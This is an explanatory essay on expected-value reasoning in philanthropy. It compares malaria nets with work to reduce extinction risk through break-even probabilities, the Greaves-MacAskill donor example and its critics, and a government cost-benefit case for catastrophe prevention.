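# Do numerical probabilities of catastrophe change what altruistic funders should fund?

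## Where a probability enters a funding decision

Altruistic funders are foundations, grant advisers and private donors who try to do as much good as they can with their money. Some fund programmes that help people now, for example by providing malaria nets, vaccines and vitamin supplements. Others fund work to prevent a catastrophe that would end or ruin humanity's future, such as an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or advanced artificial intelligence that escapes human control. Whether money should move from one kind of work to the other often seems to depend on the probability of the catastrophe. People disagree about what that probability is and whether it matters to the funding decision.

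At least one large organisation makes grants of both kinds. Founders Pledge's *Existential risk summary*, a guide for donors last updated in 2019, describes Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, as the world's largest grant-maker on global catastrophic risk. Yet the largest grant it has announced is for malaria nets, a contribution of $212 million to a joint grant of $276 million (Coefficient Giving, 2026). The organisation and its partner foundation, Good Ventures, have also committed $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028 to programmes that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*).

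### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills everyone or permanently destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) explains why a definition limited to extinction would be too narrow. Some of the outcomes that worry analysts leave survivors, such as a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns, a permanent totalitarian regime under which most people live badly, or climate change so extreme that the Earth permanently supports far fewer people. Extinction also counts only if it is premature, since humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does.

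Greaves accepts that "most" is vague. The threshold could be a loss of 90% of the future's value, though 50% would also be reasonable. It is harder to decide whether to count the loss that actually follows or the loss one should expect. Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world and looks permanent. Nobody at the time can be certain that it will last, so if only actual losses count, nobody can be certain that the takeover was an existential catastrophe. If expected losses count, as Greaves tends to prefer, the takeover qualifies as soon as the future's expected value falls far enough. A funder doesn't need to choose between these definitions, because preventing such a takeover lowers existential risk on either one.

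### Nets or a lower risk of extinction

Suppose a funder with $10 million is choosing between two proposals. One is a mass distribution of malaria nets. The other would slightly lower the risk of human extinction this century, perhaps by improving the detection of engineered viruses.

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, estimates that saving a life cost an average of $5,500 with the nets it funded in 2022–2024, and between $3,500 and $4,500 with its three other top programmes. GiveWell expects the $276 million grant, which will buy nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, to avert 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each (*Against Malaria Foundation*, 2026). If we round the cost to $5,000 a life, the funder's $10 million saves 2,000 people.

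No charity has a track record of preventing extinctions, so the funder has to estimate a grant's benefit from three parts. The first is the *baseline risk*, the probability that the catastrophe happens if the funder does nothing. The second is the fraction of that risk the project would remove. Multiplying these two gives the *difference made*, the change in probability that the grant causes. The third is the number of lives at stake.

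These probabilities are usually *credences*: a credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability. Greaves separates credences from evidential probabilities, meaning the support that a body of evidence gives to a claim whether or not anyone has worked it out. The distinction bears on the complaint that probabilities of extinction are invented. If the evidence singles out one probability, then two funders who share all their evidence and say 1% and 20% cannot both be right, and there is something for them to argue about. If there are only credences, each figure reports a state of mind. (A funder may also decline to name a single figure and work with a range.)

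To compare an uncertain result with a fairly dependable one, funders commonly use *expected value*: the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. One chance in ten of saving 50 people has an expected value of 5 lives. For the extinction project the calculation is

expected lives saved = baseline risk × fraction of the risk removed × lives at stake

or p × f × L for short. Suppose that the project removes one hundred-thousandth of the risk and that only the 8 billion people alive today count. If the baseline risk is 10%, the expected number of lives saved is 0.1 × 0.00001 × 8 billion, which is 8,000. That is four times what the nets achieve. If the baseline risk is 1%, the answer is 800 and the nets win.

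These inputs are illustrative, and the fraction removed deserves at least as much suspicion as the baseline risk. A project can also increase the risk. Research on dangerous viruses, for example, might help somebody build one. A net reduction of 1/100,000 of the risk could describe a project with a 60% chance of removing 5/100,000 of it and a 40% chance of adding the same amount. If the odds were 50:50, the expected benefit would be zero, however great the danger of extinction. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) think it too pessimistic to insist that safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. That seems fair as a general remark about careful projects, but it does not give the funder a value for f.

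The formula also requires p and L to refer to the same event. Survey estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe include outcomes such as a permanent dictatorship, which could begin without killing anyone, so multiplying them by 8 billion deaths would overstate the expected death toll. Extinction is the example here because it avoids this problem.

### The break-even probability

The nets save 2,000 people whatever the risk of extinction. The project's expected benefit grows in proportion to that risk. Somewhere the two are equal, and the baseline risk at which this happens is the *break-even probability*, where the choice flips. Setting p × f × L equal to 2,000 and solving for p gives

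break-even probability = 2,000 ÷ (f × L)

If f is 1 in 100,000 and L is 8 billion, f × L is 80,000 and the break-even probability is 2.5%. A funder who accepts the other inputs and wants to maximise expected lives saved should choose the project if their credence in extinction is above 2.5%, and the nets if it is below.

The break-even probability is lower if future people count. If humanity survives, far more people may live after the present generation than are alive in it. With an expected number of 10¹⁵ (a million billion), again purely for illustration, f × L is 10 billion and the break-even probability drops to 0.0000002, or 2 in 10 million.

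| Lives at stake | Fraction of the risk that $10 million removes | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.25% |
| 8 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 2.5% |
| 8 billion | 1 in 1 million | 25% |
| 8 billion | 1 in 10 million | none (250%) |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 10 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10 million | 2 in 100,000 |

If 8 billion lives are at stake and a project removes one ten-millionth of the risk, the formula gives a break-even probability of 250%. No probability is that high, so the nets save more lives even if extinction is certain without further action. A project that removes less than one part in 4 million of the risk cannot match the nets by saving people alive today, so the funder can skip the debate about the baseline risk.

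The decision depends on how far the funder's credence is from the break-even point. Founders Pledge judged the overall risk of global catastrophe this century to be plausibly greater than 1 in 100. Many global catastrophes fall short of extinction, but suppose that the figure applied to extinction and that the project worked against all of its causes. A funder who counts only the living could not use the estimate to choose, since "greater than 1 in 100" is compatible with both 2%, where the nets are the better choice, and 3%, where the project is. A funder who counts 10¹⁵ future lives would not need a more exact figure, because an estimate of 1% could be 50,000 times too high before the choice changed.

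The estimate for nets is also uncertain, though much less so. GiveWell's best guess is that the Congo grant is about 16 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, and the middle half of its estimates runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times. If deaths averted moved in the same proportion, $10 million would save between about 820 and 3,200 people, and the 2.5% break-even probability would lie between about 1% and 4%. That range could change the decision of a funder whose credence is near 2%, but not of one who counts 10¹⁵ lives.

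Greaves and MacAskill compare pandemic prevention with bed nets, and published estimates of the pandemic risk fall close to the probability at which the better choice changes. They take the risk of extinction from a pandemic over the next 100 years to be about 1 in 22,000, and they assume that $250 billion spent on health systems would remove 1% of it. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, the most cautious of the three totals they consider, each $100 saves 0.02 lives in expectation. Nets do slightly better, saving 0.025 lives per $100 at the $4,000 per life that they use. With the other inputs unchanged, the pandemic spending would save more lives if the risk were above about 1 in 16,000. Greaves and MacAskill draw their risk figure from research by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, which used three methods with results from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Even after Greaves and MacAskill set aside the highest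 estimate as flawed, the remaining ones fall on both sides of 1 in 16,000, so a funder who accepted the other inputs would have good reason to try to improve the probability estimate. If the expected future is 10¹⁸ lives, however, the break-even probability falls to about 1 in 160 million, and the pandemic spending is better on all three methods' estimates.

The size of the future therefore has a large effect on the comparison, and longtermists differ from other funders in giving it weight. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) describe *longtermism* roughly as the view that effects on the far future, thousands or even millions of years ahead, are a key moral priority. Greaves and MacAskill defend a strong form, in which effects on the far future mainly determine which option is best, at least in the most important decisions people face today. They count everything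 from about a century onwards as the far future. A funder can choose the extinction project without being a longtermist of either kind, because the 2.5% threshold counts only people already born.

The break-even probability is also the same for a donor with $10,000 instead of $10 million, if both effects shrink in proportion to the money. The nets then save 2 people, and the project reduces the risk by a thousandth as much.

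### When the number cancels

Some funding decisions involve no nets. Suppose the funder has already decided to spend the $10 million on preventing extinction by an engineered pandemic, and must choose between a detection network that removes two hundred-thousandths of the risk and a stockpile of protective equipment that removes one. The expected benefits are

detection network: p × 0.00002 × L

stockpile: p × 0.00001 × L

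Dividing one by the other cancels p and L, so the network is twice as good as the stockpile whether the baseline risk is 50% or one in a million, and whether 8 billion lives are at stake or 10¹⁵. Two funders should therefore agree about this choice even if they disagree greatly about the probability of extinction. They can make it by imagining the pandemic and asking which project would do more to stop it.

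The argument holds only if both projects act on the same risk, protect the same lives, and have no large benefits of another kind. If the stockpile also saves people in ordinary influenza seasons, the number of those lives does not depend on p, so the baseline risk affects the comparison again. The fractions must also stay the same when the baseline risk changes. This condition can fail, because evidence that a danger is great can also be evidence that it is hard to stop, and harder for one project than for the other.

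When two projects address different risks, part of the simplification still holds. If both catastrophes would kill everyone, L still cancels, and the funder needs only the ratio of the two baseline risks. If one project removes three times as large a fraction of the risk from pandemics as another removes from nuclear war, the pandemic project is better unless extinction by nuclear war is more than three times as likely as extinction by pandemic. Judging whether one risk is less than three times the other is much easier than estimating how likely either is.

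None of this helps the funder choose between the nets and the pandemic project. The project's value depends on p, the probability of the pandemic, and the value of the nets does not, so p does not cancel when the two are compared. Imagining the pandemic in detail shows what the project would do if the pandemic came. But the nets save lives whether it comes or not, so to compare them the funder has to give the pandemic some probability, even a rough one such as "more than 1%".

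Funders and their critics make two competing claims about these decisions, and the arithmetic supports each in some cases. The first is that the probability of catastrophe determines whether to fund prevention or bed nets. This is true when the funder's credence lies near the break-even point. The second is that funders need only compare what each grant would do in the futures that matter, because a probability adds nothing but false precision. Comparing scenarios is indeed enough when two projects attack the same risk. How much of real grant-making fits either case is an empirical question. One can investigate it decision by decision, by finding the probability that the funder used, working out how far it could have moved before the choice changed, and asking whether the funder could have reached the same choice without it.

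### Three probabilities that people confuse

Arguments about "the probability" go wrong when the people arguing have different probabilities in mind. There are three of them in the example.

The baseline risk, p, is the probability of the catastrophe. When the catastrophe comes from artificial intelligence, people often call their credence in it p(doom). The baseline risk can be large, and it is not specific to the grant.

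The probability of making a difference is p × f, which is tiny in the example even when the catastrophe is likely. At the 2.5% break-even point, it is 1 in 4 million. A funder who picks the project there gives up about 2,000 nearly assured rescues for a 1 in 4 million chance of saving 8 billion people. The two options have equal expected value, but the project will almost certainly change nothing. Some people object to staking money on such small chances. Raising the probability of extinction to 10% doesn't answer their objection, because the same project would still have only a one-in-a-million chance of making a difference.

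L depends partly on the probability of a vast future, which is easy to overlook. An expected 10¹⁵ future lives is an average weighted by probability, not a prediction of 10¹⁵ people. Greaves and MacAskill list a scenario with 10¹⁴ future lives, in which humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. Their list also includes 10¹⁸ lives on Earth if digital minds are possible and count as people, and far larger numbers if civilisation spreads through the galaxy. Someone who gives the 10¹⁸ scenario one chance in a thousand, and the 10¹⁴ scenario all the rest, expects about 10¹⁵ lives, nearly all of them from the unlikely scenario. If that person lowers the probability of the larger future to one in 100,000, the expected number drops to about 10¹⁴ and the break-even probability rises tenfold, to 2 in a million, even though the baseline risk is unchanged.

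## A donor with $10,000: malaria nets or AI safety

Shivani is an imaginary donor who wants to give $10,000 to whatever cause would do the most good with it. Greaves and MacAskill introduced her in the first version of *The case for strong longtermism*, a 2019 working paper. She could buy malaria nets or fund AI safety, meaning technical and policy work to make advanced AI systems do what people intend and to keep anyone from using them to seize permanent power. AI safety comes out so far ahead in their comparison that two critics, Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, concluded that something was wrong with the method.

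Greaves and MacAskill suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted grants would reduce the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. They also assume that smaller gifts have proportionally smaller effects. Shivani's $10,000 is 1/100,000 of the total, so it reduces the probability by 1 in 10 billion. With an expected 10¹⁵ people still to come, her gift saves

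10¹⁵ ÷ 10 billion = 100,000 lives

in expectation. Nets would save just under three, at the $3,500 per life that the paper takes from GiveWell's model of the time.

The ratio is about 35,000, so the two options would be equally cost-effective if the 0.001% were 35,000 times too high and $1 billion of AI safety work lowered the risk by only 1 in 3.5 billion. This break-even value is for the reduction in risk, not the baseline risk. Uncertainty about the nets barely affects it. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* gives a cost of roughly $3,000 to $8,000 per death averted, depending on location, as of December 2023. Across that range, the break-even value stays between 1 in 3 billion and 1 in 8 billion.

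Another of Shivani's options beats nets by a much smaller margin. Suppose she gives a world government a 1% chance of forming within 100 years, and thinks that grants worth $1 billion would raise average well-being under it by 0.1%, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the improvement lasts until the end of civilisation. Her $10,000 then does as much good as saving 100 lives, which is 35 times what the nets achieve. If she put the chance of it lasting at 1 in 50,000 instead, she should buy nets.

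### What supports the 0.001%

The figure of 10¹⁵ is the expected number of future people if civilisation has a 1% chance of surviving for the billion years that the Earth stays habitable, with 10 billion people born per century (1% of 10¹⁷). But in the 2019 paper, Greaves and MacAskill ask the reader to suppose the 0.001% without arguing for it.

In the 2021 version, Greaves and MacAskill derive their figure by multiplying two estimates. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1% over the coming century, and they estimate that $1 billion would avert at least 1% of such catastrophes. They consider the 0.1% highly conservative because expert estimates tend to fall between 1% and 10%. Surveys of 352 AI researchers and of participants at a conference on catastrophic risks both had a median of 5%. But these surveys concern the baseline risk. Greaves and MacAskill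 cite no data for the 1% that the money would avert, and they acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. The product also equals the number they had supposed two years earlier.

The later version also replaces Shivani as the main case with a whole society deciding how to spend its money, and she returns only when the argument turns to individuals. It puts the cost of nets at $4,000 per life saved. It gives three totals for the future instead of one, and the lowest is a tenth of the 2019 figure.

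| Version | Expected future lives | Lives saved by $10,000 for AI safety | Lives saved by $10,000 for nets | How many times too high the 0.001% could be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10¹⁵ | 100,000 | 2.9 | 35,000 |
| 2021, main estimate | 10²⁴ | 100 trillion | 2.5 | 40 trillion |
| 2021, low estimate | 10¹⁸ | 100 million | 2.5 | 40 million |
| 2021, restricted estimate | 10¹⁴ | 10,000 | 2.5 | 4,000 |

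Greaves and colleagues published the argument in book form in September 2025, in *Essays on Longtermism*. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney hold that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and they reach no firm conclusion about whether a more expansive form is true.

### What the exact figure adds

Shivani's choice between malaria nets and AI safety is the same whether the true figure is 0.0001%, 0.001% or 0.01%. Greaves and MacAskill more or less accept this. They wrote in 2019 that they need only one course of action to which a donor should assign a "non-minuscule credence" of having a lasting and non-negligible influence.

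A lasting influence is not enough to justify funding, since it can be for the worse. Suppose $1 billion of AI safety work will either lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points or raise it by the same amount. If Shivani thinks it has a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of harming, the expected reduction is a fiftieth of 0.001 points, which is still 700 times the break-even value. The nets are the better choice only if she puts the chance of helping below about 50.0014%. She therefore needs a view on whether the work is more likely to help or harm, even if she is very unsure about the size of the effect.

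One of Greaves and MacAskill's examples shows how hard it can be to estimate a donation's effect on risk. In 2019 they named OpenAI as one of two places where Shivani, their hypothetical donor, could fund technical and policy work on safety. OpenAI has since become a leading developer of the kind of system whose dangers her gift was supposed to reduce. Whether an early donation to OpenAI made the world safer depends on what it did with the money and how competitors reacted, and no survey of the probability of catastrophe would settle that.

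The size of the effect matters more when Shivani compares the long-term options with each other, where the 10¹⁵ cancels. AI safety beats the work on world government by a factor of 1,000, so if the 0.001% were 1,000 times too high, the two would be level, while the nets would still be far behind.

### Guesses beside measurements

Masrani, in *A case against strong longtermism*, objects that the calculation treats invented numbers as equivalent to real data. GiveWell bases its cost per life saved on studies of nets and records of child deaths, but nobody has ever measured how much a grant reduces the risk from AI. Masrani proposes comparing subjective probabilities only with each other, never with probabilities derived from data.

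The distinction is less clear than the rule requires, because the malaria estimate also depends on judgement. The charity evaluator GiveWell bases its estimate for the Congo grant on research into how well nets prevent malaria, how many children die of it in each area and how long the nets last. But it also has to judge what would have happened without the grant, which no one can observe. In *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*, GiveWell says it thinks that 46 million of the 92 million nets would not otherwise reach anyone. That number can be too low by at most a factor of two. If none of the 92 million nets would otherwise reach anyone and the benefit rose in proportion, the grant would avert 134,000 deaths instead of 67,000. The guess about AI safety could be wrong by a factor of thousands in either direction.

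Asteroid detection is a mixed case too. By 2012 NASA's Spaceguard Survey had spent $71 million and tracked more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre across. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate of 1 in 150 million for the remaining risk that one over 10 kilometres hits the Earth in the next century, and a cost of at most $1.2 billion to find the rest. They also assume that such an impact has a 1% chance of causing extinction and that advance warning would remove 5% of that danger. With the 2019 total of 10¹⁵ lives, $10,000 saves about 0.03 lives, so nets are roughly 90 times better. Nets therefore beat the long-term project with the most data behind it but lose by a factor of 35,000 to AI safety, which has the least. This gives Masrani's suspicion some support, though there is an innocent explanation. Astronomers know that the asteroid risk is small because they have searched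 for asteroids, and nobody has been able to check the risk from AI in the same way.

In *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress* (December 2020), which builds on Masrani's essay, Chugg concedes that the difference from GiveWell's estimates is one of degree, but adds that each further guess should make us more sceptical. That seems right, but the calculation can account for ordinary scepticism about the size of the effect. If Shivani thinks there is a 99% chance that AI safety work does nothing and a 1% chance that it achieves the supposed 0.001%, her gift still saves 1,000 lives in expectation. In *Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism*, Freitas-Groff makes the general point that a donor who is unsure of a probability can average over the possible values. The uncertainty would defeat the argument only if the probabilities were much lower in the cases where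 the future is larger.

Others defend subjective probabilities on the grounds that they work. A commenter on Masrani's essay called Owen noted that traders use them successfully. But traders who misjudge the odds find out by losing money, whereas Shivani will never learn whether her $10,000 prevented a catastrophe. Replying to Chugg, an advocate of forecasting called Linch suggested checking people's predictions on other questions, but admitted that such checks become fairly meaningless for very small probabilities, possibly for anything under 1 in 1,000. The 0.1% baseline risk is right at that limit, and the reduction that $1 billion is supposed to achieve, 1 in 100,000, is well below it. A good record on other questions might therefore justify some trust in a forecaster's estimate of the baseline risk, but very little in their estimate of how much a donation reduces it.

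### Can the figures defeat any charity?

Masrani also objects that a longtermist can adjust the figures to justify taking funding from any charity. Even work on existential risk could lose funding this way, because somebody could invent a larger class of risk with more lives at stake. Chugg concludes that the reasoning is irrefutable, because if a critic lowers the probability that AI safety work succeeds, its defender can raise the number of future people. In his extreme example, the credence is only 10⁻¹⁹ per cent, but a defender could outweigh that with the 10⁶⁴ future beings that Chugg attributes to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

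He understates his case when he says that AI safety would still be more than twice as effective as nets if the 0.001% fell to 0.00001%. On the paper's own figures, AI safety would then save 1,000 lives and nets about three, so AI safety would be several hundred times as effective.

Between 2019 and 2021, the main estimate of future lives in "The Case for Strong Longtermism" rose from 10¹⁵ to 10²⁴, a billionfold increase. Greaves and MacAskill had described the earlier figure as conservative, and the later one gives weight to space settlement and digital minds. They could defend both figures, but such a large change in two years gives critics some grounds to question how much to rely on either.

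A donor can guard against this by fixing a low estimate of the number of future lives in advance and seeing which projects still do more good than nets. On the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ lives, asteroid detection and pandemic preparedness both do less good than nets. AI safety does more, but Greaves and MacAskill also describe circumstances in which it would not. If the baseline risk were 0.001% and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that risk, $100 spent on AI safety would save 0.001 lives, against 0.025 through nets. They call this combination of numbers unreasonable, but acknowledge that the point is contentious.

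A single wrong assumption could also be enough to make nets the better choice. If 10¹⁴ lives are at stake and $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, nets are better when the baseline risk is below 1 in 4 million. With the same number of lives at stake and a baseline risk of 0.1%, nets are better when $1 billion removes less than 1 part in 400,000 of that risk. The first condition is hard to believe for anyone who gives the expert surveys some weight. The second is easier to believe, at least for a donor who doubts that the research will influence the companies building AI.

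The rest of the irrefutability charge is about evidence. Chugg says that one person may think AI safety work will reduce the risk by 5% and another by 10⁻¹⁹%, and nothing can settle which of them is right. If he is correct, this also undermines a fallback argument in Greaves and MacAskill's paper. They argue that even if no long-term project beats nets at present, Shivani could fund research to find one that does, or save her money until a good opportunity appears. Such research has value only if its results could change the estimates. It seems too strong to say that they never could. Researchers can study, for instance, whether a safety technique works on existing systems and whether developers adopt it. The findings would help them estimate the fraction of the risk removed, but a wide range of figures would remain plausible.

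Masrani also brings the numbers down by preferring benefits that come sooner, because tomorrow may not arrive. Greaves and MacAskill already allow for this when they give civilisation only a 1% chance of lasting a billion years. But they reject pure time preference, the view that a benefit counts for less just because it comes later, and they admit that even a modest discount rate would defeat their argument. With 100 million people born each year and a discount of 1% a year, the entire future is worth only about 10 billion present lives. Shivani's gift to AI safety would then save the equivalent of one life, and the nets nearly three. Under that assumption the exact figure does matter, since tripling the 0.001% would reverse her choice.

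### Infinitely many futures

Masrani's most technical objection is that the expected number of future lives is undefined. The set of possible futures is infinite, since we can add to any list of them a future in which somebody shouts "one", another in which somebody shouts "two", and so on. Proportions in an infinite collection can depend on how it is arranged. An endless row of alternating black and white balls looks half black, but the same balls look two-thirds black if we put two black ones before each white one. If the black balls are futures that end in catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe seems to depend on an arbitrary ordering, and Shivani is comparing three lives with a meaningless expression.

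One respondent to Masrani pointed out that Masrani's argument would also rule out probabilities for the number of guests at tomorrow's Christmas party, since someone there might shout any number, which makes the possible evenings infinite. The host can group those evenings by how many people turn up and ignore what they shout. Shivani can do the same by separating futures with an AI catastrophe from those without one, and grouping the latter by how many people live in them. The reply shows that she can use probabilities even when the possibilities are infinite. It doesn't help her choose those probabilities, so it doesn't answer the objection about guesses.

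If the number of people in larger possible futures grows faster than the probability of those futures shrinks, the expected number of lives may not be finite. Owen accepts that expectations about the future may be undefined for such reasons, but suggests that the case for attending to long-term effects would survive an artificial cap on the size of the futures considered. On the figures above, AI safety still comes out ahead if Shivani ignores every life beyond the first 10¹⁴. Owen also doubts that this problem is Masrani's real complaint. If physicists proved that the universe was finite and would end on a known date, the expectation would be well defined, but Masrani would presumably still object to the guesses.

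### What buying the nets implies

Suppose Shivani buys the nets and declines to put any number on AI safety. If she wants to save as many lives as she can in expectation, and accepts that there will be 10¹⁵ future people, her choice makes sense only if $1 billion of AI safety work would lower the risk, on balance, by less than 1 in 3.5 billion. She doesn't have to state this limit or estimate the effect more precisely, but her choice still commits her to a confident opinion about AI safety, which she claims not to have.

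Some philosophers go further and argue, usually by appealing to bets, that a rational person must have a credence in every such claim. Suppose Shivani will buy or sell, for $10, a ticket that pays $100 if there is a world government in 2100, and, for $80, a ticket that pays $100 if there isn't. A bookmaker can buy both tickets from her for $90, and she will owe $100 whatever happens. To avoid a certain loss, her two prices have to add up to $100, just as the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1.

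This shows that prices at which someone would both buy and sell must obey the rules of probability, but not that Shivani must have such prices. She could refuse the bets, or buy the first ticket only below $5 and sell it only above $20, which is one way to express an imprecise credence. She can't avoid choosing between nets and AI safety, because even leaving the money in the bank affects the people it might have saved. But she faces a single offer at fixed odds, so her choice only puts an upper or lower bound on her probability. The betting argument supports consistency among the probabilities she does have, and neither it nor the funding choice requires a precise number.

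Even the bound depends on her other beliefs. It applies to the effect of AI safety work multiplied by the number of lives at stake, so if she expects fewer people to live in the future, she can believe the effect is larger and still prefer the nets. The bound also applies only to the net effect, so she can think AI safety work has large consequences and still prefer the nets if she sees no reason to expect more good than harm from it.

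Or she may not be maximising expected lives, in which case we can't infer a probability from her choice. This is Chugg's position. He wants funders to stop looking for the optimal decision, expect every decision to have unintended bad effects, and correct those effects as they appear. That is sensible advice about most problems, but nobody can correct an extinction. Chugg still wants work on nuclear war and pandemics to continue, because those dangers exist now and matter whatever the number of future people. A funder who prefers such work to nets on those grounds, in order to save more lives, has accepted a lower bound on the difference it makes. That bound is far higher than Shivani's, because the benefit to people already alive has to justify the whole cost.

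## Counting only people alive today

Shivani's $10,000 for AI safety did far more good than nets because the calculation included 10¹⁵ future people. Many donors would leave them out. Some hold a *person-affecting view*, on which making people happy matters much more than bringing extra happy people into existence. Others doubt that anyone can estimate how many people the future will contain. For these donors the lives at stake are the 8 billion people alive now. Her gift still lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion, so it saves

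8 billion ÷ 10 billion = 0.8 lives

in expectation. At $5,000 a life, nets save two.

Nets are now the better choice, but a modest increase in the estimated effect of AI safety work would reverse that. The two options would be equal if $1 billion of AI safety work lowered the risk by 0.0025 percentage points instead of 0.001, so a donor who tripled the estimate should switch to AI safety. The break-even point rises to about four times the current estimate if nets cost $3,000 per death averted, and falls to 1.6 times if they cost $8,000.

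Greaves and MacAskill's argument held even at their cautious risk figure of 0.1% because it included the far future. If only people alive today count, and $1 billion still removes 1% of the risk, then reducing the risk saves more lives than nets only when the baseline risk is above 0.25%, so at 0.1% nets save more. At 5%, the median of the expert surveys, a $10,000 gift to risk reduction saves an expected 40 lives, 20 times as many as nets.

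A person saved from extinction may also have fewer years left than a child saved from malaria, so Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, counted years of life. If everyone died tomorrow, people would lose an average of 32.5 years each. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction this century, spread evenly, and a project that costs $1 billion a year and removes 1% of that risk. Each billion then saves about 330,000 years of life in expectation, at about $3,000 per year of life. The mean cost in his model is higher, at $9,200, probably because a few pessimistic combinations of inputs raise the average. A donor who maximises expected years of life should use the $3,000 figure. But malaria nets cost about $83 per year of life if a child saved by a net lives another 60 years. Lewis concluded that reducing extinction risk compares well with healthcare spending in rich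 countries but badly with the best global health programmes.

A catastrophe in the 2090s would kill few of the people this donor counts, because most people alive today will have died of other causes by then. Two such donors could therefore agree on a 5% risk this century and reasonably fund different things, if one expects the danger in the next decade and the other expects it near the end of the century.

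### What a government would pay

Governments don't count distant generations when they decide how much to spend on saving lives. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2024), Shulman and Thornley apply the standard method for these decisions to catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy and Thornley a philosopher at Oxford. They argue that the US government should spend far more on prevention even if future generations do not matter at all.

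They take their main risk estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next 100 years at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

or about 1.85% per decade at a constant rate. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

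These figures cover different kinds of events. Ord's 10% for AI covers existential catastrophes, some of which might leave most people alive. His 3% for engineered pandemics leaves out any that kill 5 billion people but allow humanity to recover. Shulman and Thornley mention this omission and regard their total as a minimum.

The measures they propose include vaccines and protective equipment, safer laboratories, a Nucleic Acid Observatory to look for new pathogens in wastewater, arms-control work, and research on AI safety and governance. The itemised costs come to $319.6 billion over a decade, which they round up to $400 billion. They expect the package to lower the risk of a global catastrophe during that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

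Economists compare lives with dollars using the *value of a statistical life*, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their risk by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Researchers ask people directly or infer the amount from the extra pay for dangerous jobs and from purchases such as smoke alarms. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

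Shulman and Thornley use the lowest value for a life, $7 million. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion of at most 9 billion people gives each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying, so cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation, a benefit worth $1.27 trillion. They discount this by 7% a year for ten years, as if all the costs came at the start and all the benefits at the end, which leaves $646 billion against a cost of $400 billion. Americans already alive receive about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, so the benefit exceeds the cost even if the government ignores everyone born later.

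### How small the reduction could be

The package breaks even when the benefit falls to $400 billion. On the calculation above, that happens at a reduction of 0.1 × 400 ÷ 646, or about 0.062 percentage points. The threshold depends on how the government values the lives saved:

| How the government values the benefit | Value of a 0.1-point cut | Smallest cut worth $400 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $7 million per life, 7% discount | $646 billion | 0.062 points |
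| The same, counting only Americans alive today | $517 billion | 0.077 points |
| $11.8 million per life, 3% discount | $1.6 trillion | 0.025 points |
| $100,000 per year of healthy life, 7% discount | $412 billion | 0.097 points |
| $50,000 per year of healthy life, 7% discount | $206 billion | 0.19 points |

With the 0.1-point reduction, the package passes in every row except the last. Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 points a better estimate, and with that reduction the package passes in every row.

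Ord's 17% does not appear in this calculation, but it matters indirectly because no package can remove more risk than there is. A cut of 0.062 percentage points would remove about a thirtieth of the risk over the decade if that risk is 1.85%, which sounds achievable, but more than half of it if the risk is only 0.1%.

The evidence that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points is thin. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that match what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This makes the claim easier to picture but gives no independent reason to believe it.

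A government could also approve most of the package on the record of past pandemics, without estimating the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Measures against biological threats account for about $300 billion of the cost, or $30 billion a year. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, which suggests an annual chance of 1%. The measures would have to prevent one in five of them, and whether they would is still a judgement.

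### Almost as much as longtermism

Shulman and Thornley also claim that a government guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one guided by strong longtermism. They expect the most effective measures, such as AI safety research and early detection of pathogens, to pass a cost-benefit test already. They expect further spending to achieve less and less, partly because measures overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is 1%. Safer research could halve the chance of an outbreak, and better detection could halve the chance that an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but once one is in place, the other removes only 0.25.

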